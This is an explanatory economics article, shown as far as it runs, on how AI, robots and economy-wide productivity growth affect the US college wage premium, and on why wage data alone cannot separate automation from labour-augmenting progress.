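# Separating automation from labour-augmenting technical progress in wage data

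## What are the skill premium, automation and labour-augmenting technical progress?

In the United States, workers with a university degree earn much more than workers who finished only high school. Economists call this gap a skill premium, and for half a century they have used it to study how new technology affects different groups of workers. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes that harder. AI systems now write code, draft legal documents and help diagnose disease, work that employers used to give to graduates, so AI may narrow the gap. Other technical progress makes workers in general more productive at the same time, and observed pay reflects only the combined effect.

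In the second quarter of 2020, full-time workers aged 25 and over had median weekly earnings of $1,416 if they held at least a bachelor's degree and $788 if they had only a high school diploma, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) series in Generations College's *Earning Outcomes Data (2020-2025)* (2026). ChatGPT was released in late 2022, and by the second quarter of 2026 the medians were $1,768 and $994, according to BLS's *Quartiles and selected deciles of usual weekly earnings by educational attainment*. Graduates earned 1.80 times as much as high school workers at the start and 1.78 times as much at the end, although the ratio rose to 1.85 in between. Median pay rose by about a quarter in both groups, before adjusting for inflation.

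A flat college wage premium may mean that AI had no effect on relative pay, or that AI cut the demand for graduates heavily while something else raised it by almost as much. The difference matters because a premium held in place by two large opposing forces can change quickly once either of them weakens. The premium has also stagnated before, and the Minneapolis Fed's *What happened to the college wage premium* describes research by Bengali, Valletta and Zhao into the cause. They considered both a growing supply of graduates and weaker demand for them.

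### Measuring the premium

The skill premium is the pay of high-skill workers relative to low-skill workers. The usual measure is the college premium, which compares college graduates with people who finished only high school. In 2025 the median worker with only a bachelor's degree earned $1,578 a week, against $966 for high school graduates, according to BLS's *Median weekly earnings of full-time wage and salary workers*, a ratio of 1.63. Including people with advanced degrees raises the ratio to 1.80, so reported premiums can differ considerably depending on which graduates are counted.

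Economists mostly work with the difference in logarithms instead. The natural logarithm of 1.63 is 0.49, or 49 log points, where a log point is one hundredth. Small changes in log points are approximately percentage changes. In 2024 the same two medians were $1,543 and $930, a log gap of 0.506, so the premium fell by about 1.6 log points in a year. Graduates' pay therefore fell roughly 1.6% relative to high school pay, even though both rose in dollars. The approximation is poor for large gaps, since 49 log points means 63% more pay. In Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026), the log premium falls from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026, or from 87% to 78%.

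A degree is only a rough marker of skill, so the college premium is an imprecise measure of the skill premium. Acemoglu and Autor (2011), in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies*, account for this by assuming that some graduates are low-skill and some non-graduates are high-skill. If 80% of graduates and 20% of everyone else are high-skill, and high skill doubles a worker's pay, graduates earn 1.5 times as much as others on average, not twice as much. If the true skill premium then falls by a tenth, from 2 to 1.8, the college premium falls only from 1.5 to 1.41, or about 6%.

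### Two kinds of technical change

Automation is technical change that lets capital do tasks that workers did before. Capital includes machines, buildings, software and AI. *Unpacking Skill Bias* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) uses the example of welding. Once robots weld well enough, firms move the task from human welders to robots. Automation shifts a task, not necessarily a whole job. Making a shirt takes design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and marketing, and a machine may take over one of these while people do the rest.

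Labour-augmenting technical progress makes each hour of work more productive, as if there were more workers. If 100 workers become 10% more efficient, their employer has the equivalent of 110. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, stress that such a gain applies to every task the workers do and leaves the division of tasks between people and machines roughly unchanged. The progress is uniform if it raises the efficiency of both skill groups equally, and skill-biased if it raises that of skilled workers more.

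Some economists do not separate automation from labour-augmenting technical progress. James Bessen argued in 2017 that automation mostly makes labour more productive, and he modelled it as labour-augmenting progress. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Modeling Automation*, objected that labour-augmenting progress raises wages for any realistic choice of parameters. Such a model therefore almost never predicts that a machine will lower the pay of the people it replaces, but Acemoglu and Restrepo had found evidence that industrial robots did this in some US local labour markets.

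The word "augmentation" can be misleading. In studies of AI at work, it means that the worker keeps the task and the AI helps, as when a lawyer asks a chatbot to criticise a draft contract. That describes one task on one occasion and doesn't settle how pay will change. The help may make every hour of the lawyer's time worth more, or it may let a paralegal do the drafting. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the second change standardisation, in which complex tasks become simple enough for less skilled workers to do cheaply. And if the chatbot does steps that the lawyer once did by hand, the "augmented" task also includes some automation.

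### The supply-and-demand equation

To link the skill premium to technology, economists usually start with a model of H high-skill workers and L low-skill workers. Its key parameter is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how strongly employers shift from one group to the other when relative pay changes. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in the relative pay of high-skill workers leads employers to cut the ratio of high-skill to low-skill workers by about 2%. If σ is near zero, employers need the two groups in nearly fixed proportions, whatever their wages. If σ is infinite, the groups are interchangeable.

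A production function is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. In a CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"), σ stays the same whatever the mix of inputs. Acemoglu and Autor write it, for the two groups, as

Y = [(AL·L)^((σ−1)/σ) + (AH·H)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is output and AL and AH are the efficiency of low-skill and high-skill workers. The substitution need not happen inside a firm. The same formula fits an economy in which each group makes a different good and consumers switch between the goods as prices change.

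Now suppose that competition makes firms pay each group what its last hour adds to output. Dividing one wage by the other and taking small changes gives the standard equation for the premium:

d ln(wH/wL) = −(1/σ) d ln(H/L) + ((σ−1)/σ) d ln(AH/AL)

Here wH and wL are the wages of high-skill and low-skill workers, so the left side is the change in the log premium ("d ln" means a small proportional change). The first term on the right is supply, and the premium falls when the number of high-skill workers per low-skill worker rises. The second term is demand, which depends on the relative efficiency of the two groups. Skill-biased progress raises the premium only if σ is greater than one. More efficient graduates produce more per hour, but the extra output lowers the price of what they produce. When σ is above one, buyers take up the extra output readily enough for graduates to gain. At exactly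 one the two effects cancel, and below one graduates' relative wage falls.

The best-known estimate of σ comes from Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*. They sorted American workers into college and high school "equivalents", counting someone with some college as 0.29 of a college graduate and 0.69 of a high school graduate. Nobody can observe AH/AL directly, so they assumed that relative demand followed a linear trend. They then regressed the log premium on the log of relative supply and a time trend, using 25 yearly observations. The coefficient on supply, which equals −1/σ, was −0.709, so σ is about 1.4.

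Their other coefficient implies that the premium would have risen by 3.3 log points a year if the relative supply of college workers had stayed constant. But that supply grew by about 4.5% a year, which on the same estimate lowered the premium by 3.2 log points a year. The two effects nearly cancelled, so the premium had almost no trend over the period as a whole.

Katz and Murphy were themselves "somewhat skeptical" of their elasticity of 1.4, which they estimated from 25 observations that are not independent of one another. Acemoglu and Autor put most estimates between 1.4 and 2. A more recent meta-analysis, *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution*, corrects for measurement error and for journals' tendency to favour some results, and finds a mean of 4 with a lower bound of 2. The difference matters in practice. The table applies the equation to three changes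 of 10 log points each and gives the resulting change in the premium, also in log points.

| σ | More high-skill workers per low-skill worker (H/L up 10) | Skill-biased progress (AH/AL up 10) | Uniform progress (AH and AL both up 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −7.1 | +2.9 | 0 |
| 2 | −5.0 | +5.0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2.5 | +7.5 | 0 |

The last column is zero for any elasticity. If everyone becomes 10% more efficient, AH and AL rise by the same proportion, so their ratio doesn't change and the second term of the equation is zero. A high school worker's weekly wage rises from $1,000 to $1,100, and a graduate's from $1,600 to $1,760. The dollar gap widens from $600 to $660, but the ratio stays at 1.6. So in this simple model, which has workers but no machines, uniform progress raises wages without changing the skill premium.

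### What automation does to pay

The standard equation has no term for automation. In *Unpacking Skill Bias*, Acemoglu and Restrepo add one that depends on the range of tasks each group performs. When capital takes over some of low-skill workers' tasks, the premium rises by 1/σ times the fraction of tasks they lose, weighted by their productivity in each task. With σ at 1.4, a 5% loss raises the premium by about 3.6 log points. If graduates lose 5% of their tasks instead, the premium falls by the same amount. Acemoglu and Restrepo mention this reversal in a footnote and give AI as one example.

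Automation affects the level of wages in two opposing ways. Through the displacement effect, demand falls for workers whose tasks capital takes over. Through the productivity effect, cheaper production expands output, which raises demand for labour in the tasks that people still do. Suppose automation takes 5% of all workers' tasks and raises output by 2%. In the simplest version of the model, where the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, the average wage falls by 3%. If output rises by 8% instead, the wage rises by 3%. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that highly productive machines threaten wages less than "so-so" ones, which are just good enough for firms to adopt but save little money. Their example is automated customer service.

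The labour share, meaning the fraction of output paid to workers, falls from 60% to about 57% in both versions of that example, because pay lags behind output whether pay rises or falls. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the output growth not explained by growth in measured inputs. If a firm uses 2% more labour and capital and produces 3% more, its TFP has grown by about 1%. Automation and labour-augmenting progress both raise TFP.

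### Why robots and AI may pull in opposite directions

Industrial robots weld, paint and assemble, and most of the people who did that work had no degree, so economists expected robots to widen the skill premium. Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to assess whether AI could do each of 19,200 tasks in 862 occupations, and separately whether robots and older machinery could. AI could do about a third of the tasks by this assessment, a share similar to that for the older technology. The tasks robots could do were concentrated in manual occupations, and those AI could do in cognitively demanding ones. This suggests that workers in cognitively demanding occupations are more exposed to AI. However, these are a model's estimates of feasibility, already dated given how fast AI has improved, and they don't measure how much employers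 use AI.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Low-Skill and High-Skill Automation*, modelled how automating each kind of work affects wages. In their model, graduates who lose tasks to AI start to compete for work that less skilled people do, which can push down the wages of both groups. The group whose tasks are automated always loses more, so low-skill automation widens the skill premium and high-skill automation narrows it.

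That result depends on assuming two skill groups. Acemoglu and Loebbing (2026), in *Automation and Polarization*, allow for a continuous range of skills and let capital take over moderately complex tasks. In their model, the skill premium can move first in one direction and then in the other as capital becomes more productive. It is therefore reasonable to expect the graduate premium to fall if AI does graduate work, but that won't necessarily happen.

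Bloom, Prettner and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Skill Premium*, share the expectation, provided that AI can replace high-skill workers more easily than low-skill workers can. They also warn that progress which raises the productivity of both groups would obscure AI's effect in observed data. This is puzzling under the standard equation, where progress that raises both groups' productivity equally cancels out. Such progress can obscure AI's effect only if it changes the premium in some other way, which becomes possible once AI enters the production function as an input that competes with workers.

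## How can productivity growth for all workers hide the effect of AI on the skill premium?

When workers are the only input, equal productivity growth for all workers doesn't change the skill premium, because the balance between the two skill groups stays the same. When robots and AI systems are also inputs, the premium can change. If every worker becomes twice as efficient while the stock of these machines stays the same, each unit of effective labour faces half as much competition from them. This can affect the two groups differently, because robots compete mainly with one and AI perhaps mainly with the other.

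### A model with robots and AI

Bloom and colleagues set out a model of this kind in 2023, revised it in 2024 and published it in the journal *Finance Research Letters* in 2025. It has two kinds of workers, low-skill (L) and high-skill (H), and three kinds of capital. Traditional capital K consists of machines and assembly lines that need people to run them. Robots P replace low-skill workers, and AI capital G, the stock of AI systems, replaces high-skill workers. In the notation used so far, output is

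Y = K^α · [β3·(β1·L^θ + (1−β1)·P^θ)^(γ/θ) + (1−β3)·(β2·H^φ + (1−β2)·G^φ)^(γ/φ)]^((1−α)/γ)

This is a nested CES function, with two CES functions inside a larger one. The first inner bracket, or nest, combines low-skill workers and robots into "low-skill output". The second combines high-skill workers and AI into "high-skill output". The outer bracket combines the two outputs, and traditional capital multiplies the result. The β parameters are weights, and α is the share of income that goes to traditional capital. The remaining three parameters determine how easily one input replaces another.

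| Parameter | What substitutes for what | Value in the simulation | Elasticity of substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | Robots for low-skill workers | 3/4 | 4 |
| φ | AI for high-skill workers | 1/2 | 2 |
| γ | High-skill output for low-skill output | 1/3 | 1.5 |

Each elasticity equals 1/(1 − parameter), so a higher parameter means easier substitution. The first two values have less evidence behind them than they may seem to. Bloom and colleagues chose φ to make AI a weaker substitute for graduates than robots are for manual workers, rather than estimating it from data on AI.

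### When AI narrows the premium

Wages are competitive, as in the standard model. Write U for the contents of the low-skill nest, β1·L^θ + (1−β1)·P^θ, and S for the contents of the high-skill nest, β2·H^φ + (1−β2)·G^φ. Dividing the high-skill wage by the low-skill wage then gives

wH/wL = c · H^(φ−1) · L^(1−θ) · U^(1−γ/θ) · S^(γ/φ−1)

where c is a constant made up of the weights. Traditional capital has dropped out, because it raises both wages in the same proportion. AI capital appears only in S, and S grows when AI capital grows. The premium therefore falls if the exponent on S is negative, which happens when φ is greater than γ. AI must replace high-skill workers more easily than low-skill output replaces high-skill output. If φ equals γ, AI has no effect on the premium, and if φ is smaller, AI widens it.

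The condition comes from two opposing effects on graduates. More AI makes high-skill output more plentiful, so its price falls relative to low-skill output. But each graduate also has more AI to work with, so each adds more to high-skill output. Suppose AI accounts for 39% of the high-skill nest, as it does in one of the simulations below. With the parameters in the table, a 1% increase in AI capital lowers the relative price of high-skill output by about 0.26% and raises what a graduate adds to that output by about 0.195%. The premium falls by the difference, about 0.065%. In general, it falls by (φ−γ) times AI's share of the nest.

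The condition is easier to satisfy if the two skill groups are poor substitutes for each other. Economists disagree about how substitutable they are, so the direction of AI's effect on the premium in this model is also in dispute. Bloom and colleagues use an elasticity of 1.5, close to Katz and Murphy's estimate of 1.4. Acemoglu and Autor's range goes up to 2, which is the lower bound in the more recent meta-analysis. At 2, γ rises to 1/2, which equals φ, so AI has no effect on the premium. At the meta-analysis mean of 4, AI with the assumed value of φ would widen the premium. For AI to narrow it, the elasticity of substitution between AI and graduates would have to be above 4.

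Bloom and colleagues illustrated the result with American data, mostly for 2019. They counted 98.3 million workers without a university degree, 58.4 million with one, and industrial robots worth $17.3 billion. They then increased the stock of AI capital and held everything else fixed. The last column of the table is calculated from their equation.

| AI capital | Skill premium | AI's share of the high-skill nest |
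|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 0% |
| Half the value of robots | 1.70 | 39% |
| Equal to the value of robots | 1.62 | 48% |
| Twice the value of robots | 1.52 | 56% |

The first $8.65 billion of AI has by far the largest effect per dollar because the first units of a new input are extremely productive in a CES function.

Bloom and colleagues attach two other cautions to these figures. First, the premium hardly responds to AI if φ and γ are close together. Second, other inputs will grow alongside AI, and more robots would offset part of its effect. They give their warning about labour-augmenting progress only a sentence or two, but their equation is enough to work out how such progress obscures AI's effect on the premium, and by how much.

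### Why uniform progress moves the premium

If every worker's efficiency is A, then L workers do the work of A·L and H workers do the work of A·H. We then substitute these into the premium equation and collect the powers of A.

- High-skill labour contributes A to the power φ−1.
- Low-skill labour contributes A to the power 1−θ.
- Taking A out of the low-skill nest contributes A to the power θ−γ, and leaves P/A in place of P.
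- Taking A out of the high-skill nest contributes A to the power γ−φ, and leaves G/A in place of G.

The four exponents add up to zero, so A remains only inside the nests. For given numbers of workers, the premium therefore depends only on P/A and G/A, the stocks of robots and AI capital per unit of labour efficiency. Doubling everyone's efficiency has the same effect on the premium as halving both stocks. Without machines, both ratios are zero and uniform progress has no effect on the premium, as in the standard equation.

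For small changes, the effect is

d ln(wH/wL)/d ln A = (φ−γ) × (AI's share of the high-skill nest) − (θ−γ) × (robots' share of the low-skill nest)

The left side is the percentage change in the premium when efficiency rises by 1%. A nest's share here means a share of income, because under competition AI's owners receive the same fraction of the nest's earnings as AI contributes to S.

The AI term is positive when φ exceeds γ. As graduates become more efficient, AI shrinks relative to their effective labour. AI had been holding down their relative pay, so the premium rises. The robot term lowers the premium, because robots had been holding down the relative pay of low-skill workers and likewise shrink relative to effective low-skill labour when those workers become more efficient. Uniform progress therefore counteracts AI directly only if the AI term is larger, or if the number of robots grows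 fast enough to keep up with effective low-skill labour.

In the simulation with AI capital at half the value of robots, the AI term is 1/6 × 0.39, or 0.065, and the robot term is 5/12 × 0.84, or 0.351. The robot term is larger by about 0.29, so a 1% rise in every worker's efficiency lowers the skill premium by about 0.29%.

### Three possible histories

Suppose an economy starts with AI capital at half the value of robots and a premium of 1.70, and labour efficiency then doubles. The effect on the premium depends entirely on whether robots and AI keep pace. The figures in this table are calculated from the published equation, and Bloom and colleagues do not report them.

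| While labour efficiency doubles | P/A | G/A | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and AI both double | Unchanged | Unchanged | 1.70 |
| Robots double, AI stays the same | Unchanged | Halved | 1.77 |
| Robots and AI both stay the same | Halved | Halved | 1.40 |

If robots and AI both double along with labour efficiency, the effect of AI on the skill premium is completely hidden. A researcher would see twice as much AI capital and an unchanged premium, and might conclude that AI has no effect on relative pay. But the premium would have risen to 1.77 if AI had stopped growing while everything else doubled, and without any AI it would be 2.00, which is 0.30 higher than it is. Growth in robots is much of the reason the premium doesn't change. If AI and labour efficiency doubled but robots did not, the premium would fall to about 1.35.

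This history is less contrived than it may seem. In Acemoglu and Loebbing's model, firms can get as much capital as they want at a fixed cost. When all workers become more efficient, output grows, firms buy proportionally more capital, and relative wages don't change. The efficiency parameter only scales all wages by the same proportion, so Acemoglu and Loebbing can set it last, to match the median wage in 1980. If robots and AI are supplied in the same way, they will grow in proportion to labour efficiency in the long run. The other two histories are more plausible over shorter periods, or if, for example, a chip shortage limits the supply of machines.

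If all workers become twice as efficient and the stock of robots doubles but the stock of AI stays the same, part of AI's effect on the skill premium disappears. AI had lowered the premium from 2.00 to 1.70, and the doubling raises it to 1.77, reversing about a quarter of the fall, measured in logarithms. Someone who looked only at the premium would think AI had become less of a threat to graduates' pay, even though the amount of AI hadn't changed.

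If the stocks of robots and AI capital stay constant, general progress lowers the skill premium from 1.70 to 1.40, as growth in AI capital could. A researcher who assumed constant labour efficiency would wrongly infer from this fall that AI capital had grown about ninefold. Bloom, Prettner and colleagues (2024) suggest, in a policy brief on their model, that AI may help explain why the premium grew more slowly in the 2000s and 2010s than in the previous two decades. Under their equation, the slowdown could also have occurred because workers' efficiency grew faster than the stock of robots. More generally, economists have proved that data on wages and input quantities cannot distinguish between such explanations without further assumptions.

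The amount of masking also depends on how fast labour efficiency and AI capital grow. Suppose labour efficiency grows by 2% a year and AI capital by 30%. Since only G/A matters in the high-skill nest, uniform progress offsets only about a thirteenth of AI's growth. Complete masking requires the two to grow at similar rates, which is easier to imagine for a mature technology than for one that firms have just begun to adopt. While AI is spreading quickly, uniform progress can hide only a small part of its effect through this channel, although changes in robots or in the supply of graduates may hide more.

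### Pay can rise while AI holds it down

A simpler kind of masking affects the level of pay rather than the ratio. AI may keep graduates' pay below what they would otherwise have earned, even while their pay rises every year.

Suppose a graduate earns $2,000 a week and a worker without a degree earns $1,000. According to the Bloom equation, introducing AI worth half the stock of robots lowers the graduate's pay by 10% and raises the other worker's by about 6%, if traditional capital doesn't change. If labour efficiency and every kind of capital also grow by 20%, both wages rise by a further 20%.

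| | Graduate | Worker without a degree | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no growth | $2,000 | $1,000 | 2.00 |
| AI only | $1,800 | $1,062 | 1.70 |
| Growth only | $2,400 | $1,200 | 2.00 |
| AI and growth | $2,160 | $1,274 | 1.70 |

With both AI and growth, the graduate's pay rises by 8%, which looks like a modest gain if we consider only graduates' pay. But the same person would have earned $2,400 a week without AI, so AI reduces their pay by $240 a week. The roughly 25% rise in American graduates' median pay between 2020 and 2026 is therefore no evidence that AI left their pay unharmed, even before allowing for inflation.

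Looking at the premium solves this problem, because growth that raises both wages equally cancels out of the ratio. The premium falls from 2.00 to 1.70 with or without growth. However, it does not reveal the masking that occurs in the ratio itself when P/A or G/A changes. It also does not show whether a lower premium comes from graduates losing or from everyone else gaining.

General productivity gains can hide losses at the bottom of the pay scale in the same way. Acemoglu and Loebbing simulated a further 79% fall in the cost of capital, equal to the fall between 1980 and 2016. Wages rose even for the lowest-paid, because cheaper capital also made tasks that firms had already automated more productive. Lowering the efficiency of all workers to remove that general gain would leave the median wage roughly constant and reduce real wages at the bottom considerably.

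Whether AI lowers the pay of workers as a whole is a separate question, which depends on whether the productivity effect outweighs the displacement effect. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) examines a model with one kind of labour and an elasticity of substitution of 2 between labour and AI. In that model, more AI usually raises wages. It lowers them only if the elasticity of substitution between physical capital and the combination of labour and AI is below about two-thirds. Bloom and colleagues set the corresponding elasticity to one, which favours wage growth.

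### How much the numbers can bear

In their policy brief, Bloom and colleagues call it "reassuring" that their model gives a skill premium of 2.00 without AI, close to the American figure for the 2000s. They take this as a sign that the model predicts the premium correctly from reasonable parameters and observed inputs. A simple way to test this is to change the units of measurement, which should not affect what a model implies about the economy.

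The formula gives 2.00 only if labour is measured in persons and capital in dollars. If capital is measured in thousands of dollars instead and the weights stay the same, the premium without AI is 0.73, so graduates earn less than people without degrees. AI worth half the stock of robots then lowers the premium by 0.7% rather than 15%.

The weights cause the problem. In a CES function, a weight such as β1 has meaning only for a given choice of units, because the function adds a term in workers to a term in dollars. Economists can use any units as long as they then choose the weights to fit an observed fact, such as the share of an industry's income that goes to robots. Bloom and colleagues set the weights at 0.9, 0.95 and 2/3, and justify this by saying that their central result doesn't depend on them. The direction of AI's effect doesn't, but the premium of 2.00 and the size of its fall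 do.

The incomes implied by the published inputs are hard to believe. Robots account for about 84% of the low-skill nest and earn about 47% of all output, while all workers earn about 19%. Yet the robots are worth only $17.3 billion, one four-thousandth of the $69 trillion of traditional capital, which earns a third of output. Acemoglu and Loebbing put the income share of all American equipment and software at 16% in 1980, and it had risen by only about one percentage point by 2016. The AI figures are similarly hard to believe, because $8.65 billion of AI, about $55 per worker, lowers the skill premium by 15% in the simulation.

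The published premiums of 1.70, 1.62 and 1.52 are therefore not forecasts, and neither are the calculated 1.77 and 1.40. The condition that φ must exceed γ still holds, because it doesn't depend on the weights or units. The finding that the premium depends on P/A and G/A also holds. The two shares in the formula for uniform progress no longer hold, so neither does the conclusion that such progress lowers the premium.

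With the assumed elasticities, uniform progress lowers the premium only if robots' share of the low-skill nest is more than 40% of AI's share of the high-skill nest. If robots make up 5% of the low-skill nest and AI makes up 20% of the high-skill nest, doubling efficiency raises the premium by about 0.9% when neither stock grows. Uniform progress then hides AI's effect, whereas in the earlier case it looked like AI's effect, but both changes are small. Uniform progress can move the premium a lot in this model only if machines already do a large part of each group's work.

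The 10% fall in graduates' pay is just as sensitive to the calibration. The 2023 version of the paper states that more AI lowers high-skill wages when φ exceeds γ, but that condition determines only whether they fall relative to low-skill wages. Graduates also gain from the growth in output that AI brings. At the paper's parameter values, and with traditional capital fixed, their pay falls only if the high-skill nest earns less than half of the income that doesn't go to traditional capital. In the calibration it earns about 16% before AI arrives, because robots earn so much. But 58.4 million graduates earning twice as much per person as 98.3 million other workers receive about 54% of all wages. If the nests divided income in roughly that proportion, AI would slightly raise graduates' pay, and the skill premium would fall because other workers gained more.

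Better estimates of substitution would help, as Bloom and colleagues acknowledge, but most existing estimates of substitution between capital and skill concern older machinery.

### Does AI mainly replace high-skill workers?

All of this assumes that AI belongs in the high-skill nest. If AI mostly did low-skill work, it would widen the premium, as robots do, at least with the elasticities in the simulation. Uniform progress could then hide a widening of the premium rather than the narrowing that Bloom and colleagues expect it to hide.

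Measures of exposure mostly support their assumption. *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the International Labour Organization (ILO), reports that higher-skill and higher-wage occupations are the most exposed across different measures, although results vary widely with the method. AI may still help exposed workers do their jobs rather than substitute for their labour.

Pay data also provide some evidence. Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2025), in *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions*, found that each doubling of AI innovation in a region lowered the labour share by 0.5% to 1.6%. High- and medium-skill workers did particularly badly, mainly through lower wages. However, the data go back to 2000, so much of this innovation preceded generative AI, and they measure innovation in a region rather than use by its employers. In the United States, *Practice Makes Perfect*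 (2026) links generative AI to lower returns to schooling, with the largest effect on the pay of highly educated workers. The estimated wage effect for a college-educated worker is 0.9% in the second-lowest fifth of exposure and 3.0% in the highest.

Other evidence points to workers in the middle. According to Párraga Pérez's (2025) summary in *Generative AI and Jobs*, the ILO's own 2025 index ranks clerical and digital roles as the most exposed. Software developers usually have degrees, but many clerical workers don't. AI that replaces both groups belongs partly in each nest and could raise or lower the skill premium.

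Acemoglu and Loebbing pose the most direct challenge, because they expect AI to increase inequality more than earlier automation did. They represent AI as capital that becomes more productive in tasks that firms have not yet automated, both simple and complex. They compare this with a uniform 79% fall in the cost of capital that raises total output by the same amount. In their simulation, the lowest-paid workers fare worse with AI than with the uniform fall because they lose tasks, while the highest-paid and most skilled gain more because they keep their tasks and benefit from cheaper inputs.

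This result depends heavily on which tasks capital is assumed to do best at the outset. Acemoglu and Loebbing infer capital's strengths from the effects of automation between 1980 and 2016, and let AI spread outwards from the tasks capital already did best. This assumption is reasonable if AI extends older software. It is less convincing for systems that write legal drafts and computer code but cannot clean a hotel room. If AI's greatest strength lies in complex tasks, the losses should fall higher up the pay scale.

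AI could also widen the premium by making some skilled workers more valuable. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) divides workers into those whom AI can replace and those who complement it, and assumes that companies need both to build AI. Since AI is a perfect substitute for the replaceable workers, its price must equal their wage as long as firms use both. Better AI lowers the cost of producing AI at given wages, so complementary workers' wages must rise relative to replaceable workers' wages until price and cost match again. If the complementary workers are mostly graduates, AI raises the college premium. But the model doesn't group workers by education, and many graduates may turn out to be replaceable.

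The premium could even narrow without AI replacing graduates. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which adults with high school or postsecondary education solved the same business problem, with or without an AI assistant. The more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher without AI. Both groups improved with AI, and the gap shrank by 75%, to 0.139. The experiment measured performance on one task, not pay. But if employers came to pay for such performance, less educated workers would gain because AI made them more efficient. The standard equation represents this as a rise in the relative efficiency of low-skill labour, which adding AI capital to the high-skill nest cannot capture. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, likewise attribute most of AI's equalising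 effect to skilled tasks becoming easier, not to automation.

Education may not be the right dividing line. Davis's Dallas Fed article, *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, distinguishes between knowledge people can learn from textbooks and knowledge they gain only through experience. If AI can reproduce only textbook knowledge, it will replace recent graduates and help experienced ones. The Bloom model puts both in the same group, so losses for recent graduates could offset gains for experienced ones and leave the average premium unchanged, even without uniform progress. The evidence on experience is mixed so far. Among workers with a college credential, *Practice Makes Perfect* finds that the return to experience rose by 0.43 log points three years into a career but fell by 0.12 after twenty-five years, although the later fall is imprecisely estimated.

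## Why can wage data alone not separate the two?

In the Bloom model, every change in the skill premium has a known cause, because the modeller chooses how much AI there is and how efficient workers are. Economists who study actual wage data have to infer the causes from wages, but many combinations of automation and labour-augmenting progress lead to the same wages.

### Adding tasks to the standard equation

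With the term that Acemoglu and Restrepo add for tasks that move between workers and capital, the standard equation becomes

d ln(wH/wL) = −(1/σ) d ln(H/L) + ((σ−1)/σ) d ln(AH/AL) + (1/λ) d ln(ΓH/ΓL)

Here ΓH and ΓL are the ranges of tasks that high-skill and low-skill workers perform, with more weight on the tasks in which that group is more productive. The new elasticity, λ, measures how easily the economy can substitute one task for another. It is never larger than σ, because σ also includes the shifting of tasks between the two groups in response to relative pay.

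The last term holds supply and efficiency fixed, so it measures only changes in which tasks capital can do or which tasks exist. As before, the premium falls by 1/σ times the fraction of tasks that graduates lose. This formula accounts for employers reassigning other tasks in response to the new wages.

New tasks enter the same term. If graduates are best suited to them, they raise the premium by 1/σ times their weight relative to graduates' existing tasks. This can matter a lot over long periods, since, as Acemoglu and Restrepo point out, all programming occupations are new since the first half of the twentieth century. If AI takes 5% of graduates' tasks and also creates new graduate tasks with the same weight, the term is zero. So even a perfect measurement of the term would give only the net effect.

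Wage data alone provide too few equations to separate automation from labour-augmenting progress. Katz and Murphy's 25 yearly observations give 25 equations. If relative efficiency can take any value in any year, the 25 efficiencies and σ already make 26 unknowns. A task-share term that can also vary each year adds 25 more, for a total of 51. Katz and Murphy could estimate σ only because they assumed a linear trend in efficiency and included no task-share term, which left three unknowns: σ, the trend's slope and its starting level.

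Using both wages instead of their ratio doubles the number of equations but adds at least one unknown a year, because the level of pay depends on workers' overall productivity. Including machines adds more unknowns, although data on capital stocks can supply some of them.

### How automation and efficiency cancel

Suppose automation on its own would cut the skill premium by 3%. If σ is 1.4, this happens when capital takes over 4.2% of graduates' tasks, since 4.2/1.4 = 3. A 1% rise in the efficiency of graduates relative to other workers raises the premium by 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29%. A 10.5% rise would therefore offset the effect of automation and leave the premium unchanged.

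The table repeats the calculation for other values of σ. All changes are in log points.

| σ | Loss of graduate tasks that cuts the premium by 3 | Rise in graduates' relative efficiency that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 4.2 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 |

If σ is 2 instead of 1.4, the rise in efficiency needed to offset the same 3% fall drops from 10.5% to 6%. The required rise is even more sensitive to σ if we fix the amount of automation instead of its effect on pay. To offset the loss of 4.2% of graduates' tasks, relative efficiency has to rise by 10.5% if σ is 1.4, 4.2% if σ is 2 and only 1.4% if σ is 4. Estimates of σ cover this whole range. If σ is exactly 1, no rise is large enough, because relative efficiency doesn't affect the premium.

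The same arithmetic makes a falling premium hard to interpret. With σ at 1.4, graduates' relative pay would fall by about 3% if they lost 4.2% of their tasks, or if their relative efficiency fell by 10.5%. Their relative efficiency would fall that much if AI assistants made everyone else 10.5% more efficient, as the experiment with the business problem suggests they might, even if graduates got no worse at anything. So we can't tell from the premium alone whether graduates lost work to machines or other workers caught up. The two cases affect output differently, which is why Acemoglu and Restrepo also look at productivity growth.

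### The impossibility theorem

Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978) proved in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change* that adding data on the stock of capital, its price and total output is still not enough. Their theorem concerns an economy with two inputs, capital and labour, whose technology has two unknown features, the elasticity of substitution between the inputs and the bias of technical change. The bias is how far technical change raises one input's contribution to output relative to the other's when the quantities of both stay the same.

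Diamond and colleagues showed that if one production function fits the whole history of output, inputs and prices, then so does another with "an arbitrary elasticity or bias at the observed points" (quoted in Stewart and Li, *Are Factor Biases and Substitution Identifiable?*). They presented an early version of this result in 1965, so economists have known about the problem for about sixty years.

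The combinations of capital and labour that could produce this year's output form a curve. The data give one point on this curve, the combination that firms actually used. They also give the slope at that point, because cost-minimising firms choose the combination at which the slope matches relative prices.

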